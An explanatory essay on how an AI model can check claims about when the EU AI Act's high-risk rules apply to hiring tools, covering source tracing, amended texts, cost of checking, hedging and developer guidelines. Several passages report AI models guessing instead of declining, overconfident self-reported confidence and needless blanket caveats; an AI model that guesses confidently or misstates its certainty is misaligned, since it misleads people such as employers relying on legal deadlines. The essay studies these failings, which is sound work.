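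A model can avoid this mistake with a fairly simple procedure:

1. Identify the type of claim.
2. Find its root.
3. Open the official text in its current version.
4. Read the exceptions, dates and amendments.
5. Count independent roots, not pages.
6. State the claim with its source and date.

### Which source can answer the question

A model should first identify the type of claim, because the type determines where to look. The employer's question depends on whether the rules apply yet, which is a matter of legal status that the Act's text settles, and on whether this tool is high-risk, which is partly a matter of interpretation.

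A model can't assume that officials did what the text told them to do. Under the provision on classifying AI systems, which the European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces online, the Commission had to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the Commission published a draft on 19 May. A model that read only the Act could wrongly report that the guidelines had been available since February.

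Expert commentary can be a better guide to interpreting a law than the text alone. Article 6 exempts some hiring tools from the high-risk rules, including those that perform "a narrow procedural task", but it doesn't specify whether sorting CVs is such a task. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples, treats software that organises CVs into a searchable database as exempt. It treats a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk because recruiters rely mainly on its scores. A model should use these examples instead of guessing what the phrase covers, and attribute the reading to the Commission. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow the Commission's guidelines, though the guidelines are not binding.

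Commentators can also disagree about what the guidance means. Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith (2026), in *Workplace AI*, wrote that human involvement "is not relevant for the assessment" of whether a tool is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald reported that, under the same draft, a human in the loop does not change the classification by itself but may help show that the tool's task is only procedural or preparatory. An employer whose recruiters review every CV could get different advice from the two summaries. The model should open the guidelines in this case, because the disagreement is about what the Commission wrote.

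### Where the wrong date came from

The Brussels Times cited a statement by the European Commission and also mentioned EURES, an EU network that helps people find work in other European countries. SocialTalent's *Do the EU's New AI Hiring Rules Ask More Than Good Interviewing* gives the same date and attributes it to EURES guidance "reported by Informat.ro". The common source appears to be EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article dated 27 August that lists the European Labour Authority and a Commission department as its publishers.

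If so, the old date came from an official website. A model that stopped at the first official page would have repeated the date more confidently than if it had found it on a blog. Official pages also contain smaller errors. On its employment page, the European Commission cites Article 6(3)(d) for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, which is in Article 6(3)(a). The Commission also warns, at the top of its page *Article 26*, which reproduces the duties of companies that use high-risk AI, that its summaries are not legally binding. For questions of status, "official text" therefore has to mean the law itself, not any page on a government website.

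Finding the original source also helps with claims that can't be checked against a law. The Brussels Times reported that about one in four companies had begun preparing for the high-risk rules. The figure came from the Commission's statement, and before that from an unnamed online article. Before repeating it, a model would need to find out who asked which companies, and when.

### Reading the current text

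The merged text's reference number ends in a date, which shows whether the text includes the July amendment. For a high-stakes decision, the model should also compare the relevant article with the amending regulation in the Official Journal.

The date at the top of a web page is less reliable. Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 13 July but describes the amendment's publication on 24 July as a past event. Someone probably updated the page without changing the date. A page can also become outdated. Ropes & Gray gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the high-risk rules would matter for recruitment tools, which was right when the firm wrote it.

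The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for hiring tools. To see what this means for an employer, the model has to know that those sections include Article 26, which requires an employer to assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell workers and job applicants that they are subject to it. These duties all start in December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the right date at the top, but uses "comes into force" where "applies" would be correct.

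Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Resources in the EU* (2026) shows why exact wording matters. In February the firm wrote that Article 26(7) and national laws "already require" employers to inform and consult workers' representatives before they deploy high-risk AI. Article 26(7) did not apply yet, and it requires employers only to inform. National law can require more, and the firm cites a 1983 Belgian collective agreement that requires employers to consult workers' representatives about new technology with significant collective consequences. The AI Act leaves such rules in place because Article 2(11), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, allows national laws that protect workers better.

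An exception can have its own exceptions. A tool that meets one of the four conditions in Article 6(3), such as performing only a preparatory task, is normally not high-risk. But it is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. McCann FitzGerald thinks this rules out the exemption for a large share of HR software. A model that checked only the four conditions might tell the employer that a tool for ranking applicants is exempt because it only prepares for a human decision.

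Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the postponement does not suspend duties that already apply. For this employer, these include the ban on inferring emotions at work and the duty to support staff's AI literacy.

### Why the number of pages doesn't matter here

A search on the hiring question might return four pages with the August date and five with the December one. The majority would be right, but only by luck, since a search in June would probably have returned more pages with the August date. The August pages derive from the older version of Article 113, and the December pages from the version that replaced it. Once the model has read the article in force, the number of pages giving each date should not change its answer.

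Counting pages can also misclassify them. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* is subtitled "Implications for employers from 2 August 2026". A program that looked only for dates would count it in favour of the old timetable, but the page is about transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes, which did begin in August.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can trace every claim to its root, and a chatbot that took ten minutes over each question would soon lose its users. A model should check a claim when

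p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the unchecked answer is wrong, L is the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of checking. The amounts below are invented.

| Question | p | L | Expected loss, p × L | Cost of checking, c | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, about a settled law | 10% | €0.50 | €0.05 | €0.20 | No |
| Casual, about a recently amended law | 60% | €0.50 | €0.30 | €0.20 | Yes |
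| Employer, about a hiring tool | 10% | €20,000 | €2,000 | €20 | Yes |

The 60% is plausible, because ChatGPT-5.1 got 60% of the questions wrong in the test on German statutes when it answered from memory about laws that had changed after its training. For the employer, checking pays if the chance of error is above 0.1% (€20 divided by €20,000), so even a model with 99% confidence should read the regulation.

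The rule assumes that a check finds every error. If it finds only a share d of them, the expected saving is p × d × L. Suppose reading a law firm's summary costs €2 and catches 70% of errors. It saves the employer an expected €1,400 and leaves an expected loss of €600, so spending another €20 to check the regulation is still worthwhile.

The hard part in practice is estimating p and L. No one has measured p for claims about AI law, but a model can treat some features as warnings, such as a recent amendment, a staged deadline or a source that cites another summary. The harm from an error depends on who is asking. A student and an employer might type the same question, and if the context doesn't show which one is asking, the model could give a short answer and offer to check it against the regulation. It should not skip a quick check just because the question sounds casual.

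### Three answers for the employer

What the model should write depends on what it has read. Suppose its training ended in the spring of 2026 and it cannot search. A good answer would be:

> The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk tools may not apply yet. The Act treats tools that rank job applicants as high-risk, and the original start date for those rules was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, perhaps until December 2027. My information ends before a final decision. Article 113 of the current text on EUR-Lex has the date.

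This wording states a real uncertainty, which the employer can resolve by reading one article. The shorter sentence "The rules apply from 2 August 2026" would be wrong.

Now suppose the model has searched but found only the article by Komsitsky and colleagues:

> Probably not. Three lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw wrote on 17 July 2026 that the rules for hiring tools had moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. I have not seen the amending law, so I would confirm the date in Article 113. The lawyers do not explain what happens to tools already on the market.

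"Probably" is justified because lawyers who specialise in employment are unlikely to get the main date wrong. But they wrote ten days before the amendment entered into force and gave no regulation number for the employer to look up. McCann FitzGerald reported even earlier, in May, that a political agreement "has postponed" the rules, before Parliament or the Council had voted. Both firms were right about the date, but a deal can change or fail before it becomes law.

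After reading the regulation by the European Parliament and Council, the model can be much firmer:

> No. The rules for high-risk hiring tools apply from 2 December 2027, under Article 113 of the AI Act as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (checked on 5 December 2026). If your tool is on the EU market before then, the rules will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Tools meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The ban on inferring emotions at work already applies, with medical and safety exceptions, and so does the duty to support staff's AI literacy. National employment law and data protection law may require more.

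The first word answers the question, and the date of the check lets anyone who reads the answer after another amendment see that it may be out of date. The answer leaves out the exemptions in Article 6(3) because they don't apply to a tool that evaluates and ranks people. If the employer's tool only scheduled interviews, the exemptions would belong near the top of the answer.

### Specific hedges and blanket disclaimers

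A model could instead end all three answers with "AI can make mistakes, so please consult a lawyer." This is true and sometimes good advice, but if it follows every answer, right or wrong, it adds no evidence about which answers are right, just as a copied report adds no evidence for the claim it repeats. Readers have good reason to ignore it, and may then also ignore the rare warning that matters.

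The model includes "My information ends before a final decision" only when it has that gap. The employer can then see which part of the answer could be wrong, and why. The model can give the rest of the answer without hedging, because the uncertainty about the date does not affect whether the Act treats ranking tools as high-risk.

Too much caution can also be inaccurate. If a model has read Article 113 and writes "the rules may apply from December 2027", it presents a fixed date as a possibility, and the employer might reasonably conclude that the date is still under negotiation. When an answer with five caveats is cited, the next writer will shorten it and may drop the only caveat that mattered. Putting an essential condition in the same sentence as the claim is safer.

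### Stated confidence

Instead of "probably", a model could give a percentage. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that models were usually overconfident when asked how sure they were of their answers. Most of their figures were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, much as people round their own estimates. Current models may be better calibrated, but a percentage still doesn't tell the employer what to check. "80% sure" could mean that the model half-remembers the date, or that it remembers the date well but suspects an amendment.

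Wording also affects how much readers trust a claim. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better. This supports hedging that varies with the evidence. The effect of length is also a reason not to pad the employer's answer with background on the AI Act, which could make a doubtful date look well researched.

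### Declining to answer

Sometimes a model should admit that it doesn't know. Models differ greatly in how often they do this, according to Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it cannot answer a question correctly.

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
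| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misquote. It counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions that Astra didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of all Astra's answers were wrong. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the rest. About 18% of its responses will be wrong. If another answers 40% correctly and gives wrong answers to 4% of the rest, only about 2% of its responses will be wrong, but it will decline 58% of the questions. The first might be more useful for a quiz and the second for a legal deadline.

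Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute much of models' guessing to how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure.

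For the employer, too, a wrong date could be far worse than no date. A model that is unsure of the date can leave it out and still report that the Act treats ranking tools as high-risk and name the article that contains the date.

### Automatic checks

Software can also check whether a cited source supports a claim. In *How Well Do LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References?* (2024), Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether web pages supported medical statements, and its answers matched those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

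Because most citations are sound, even a good checker will raise many false alarms. Suppose 8% of citations are bad, and a checker catches 88% of those but also wrongly flags 12% of the good ones. Only about 39% of its flags will be correct, but only about 1% of the citations it passes will be bad. Such a tool is useful for choosing which citations a person should read, but much too unreliable to reject citations automatically.

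Like a human auditor, it would pass a false claim that matches the cited page, such as the August date cited to The Brussels Times.

To catch outdated sources, a tool also has to check their legal status. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested how well four models from 2025 could identify whether later court decisions had overruled, criticised or merely distinguished earlier ones. They used 239 pairs of decisions from Hellyer's study of commercial citators and his corrected labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with five broad labels and was right 79.1% of the time. GPT-5-mini did best with 16 finer labels, at 67.7%.

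These scores look less impressive given that a program that always chose the label "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. That label was acceptable for 156 of the 239 pairs. The most serious label covers decisions that are no longer good law. Gemini 2.5 Flash raised four false alarms for this label and found 21 of 30, so a lawyer who relied on it could have cited any of the nine it missed.

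The models also had help, because they saw only the paragraphs that discussed the earlier case. In practice, a tool would first have to find the right later decision among thousands, and then the right passage. But every pair in the sample had already drawn a warning from at least one commercial service, so the sample may contain more difficult cases than a lawyer would normally meet. Newer models would probably do better.

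The employer's question is easier to automate because a date filter like the one in the German test doesn't require interpreting a judge's prose. The model then has to read the right articles.

### What developers ask of their models

The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranked possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

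The ranking is sensible, but it isn't enough to determine when a model should answer. If a model's confidence in the hiring date is 60%, whether it should answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and the ranking gives only their order. The ranking also treats all hedged answers alike, so a precise warning about a possible amendment would rank no higher than a stock disclaimer.

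Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. The constitution also lists needless caveats as a fault of overcautious models. By these standards, Claude should give the employer a plain "no" if it has read Article 113, and include a warning about the date if it has not.

Written principles don't guarantee the behaviour, though. Claude Opus 5.5 came out nine months after the constitution, and in Artificial Analysis's test it still guessed on half of the questions it could not answer correctly.
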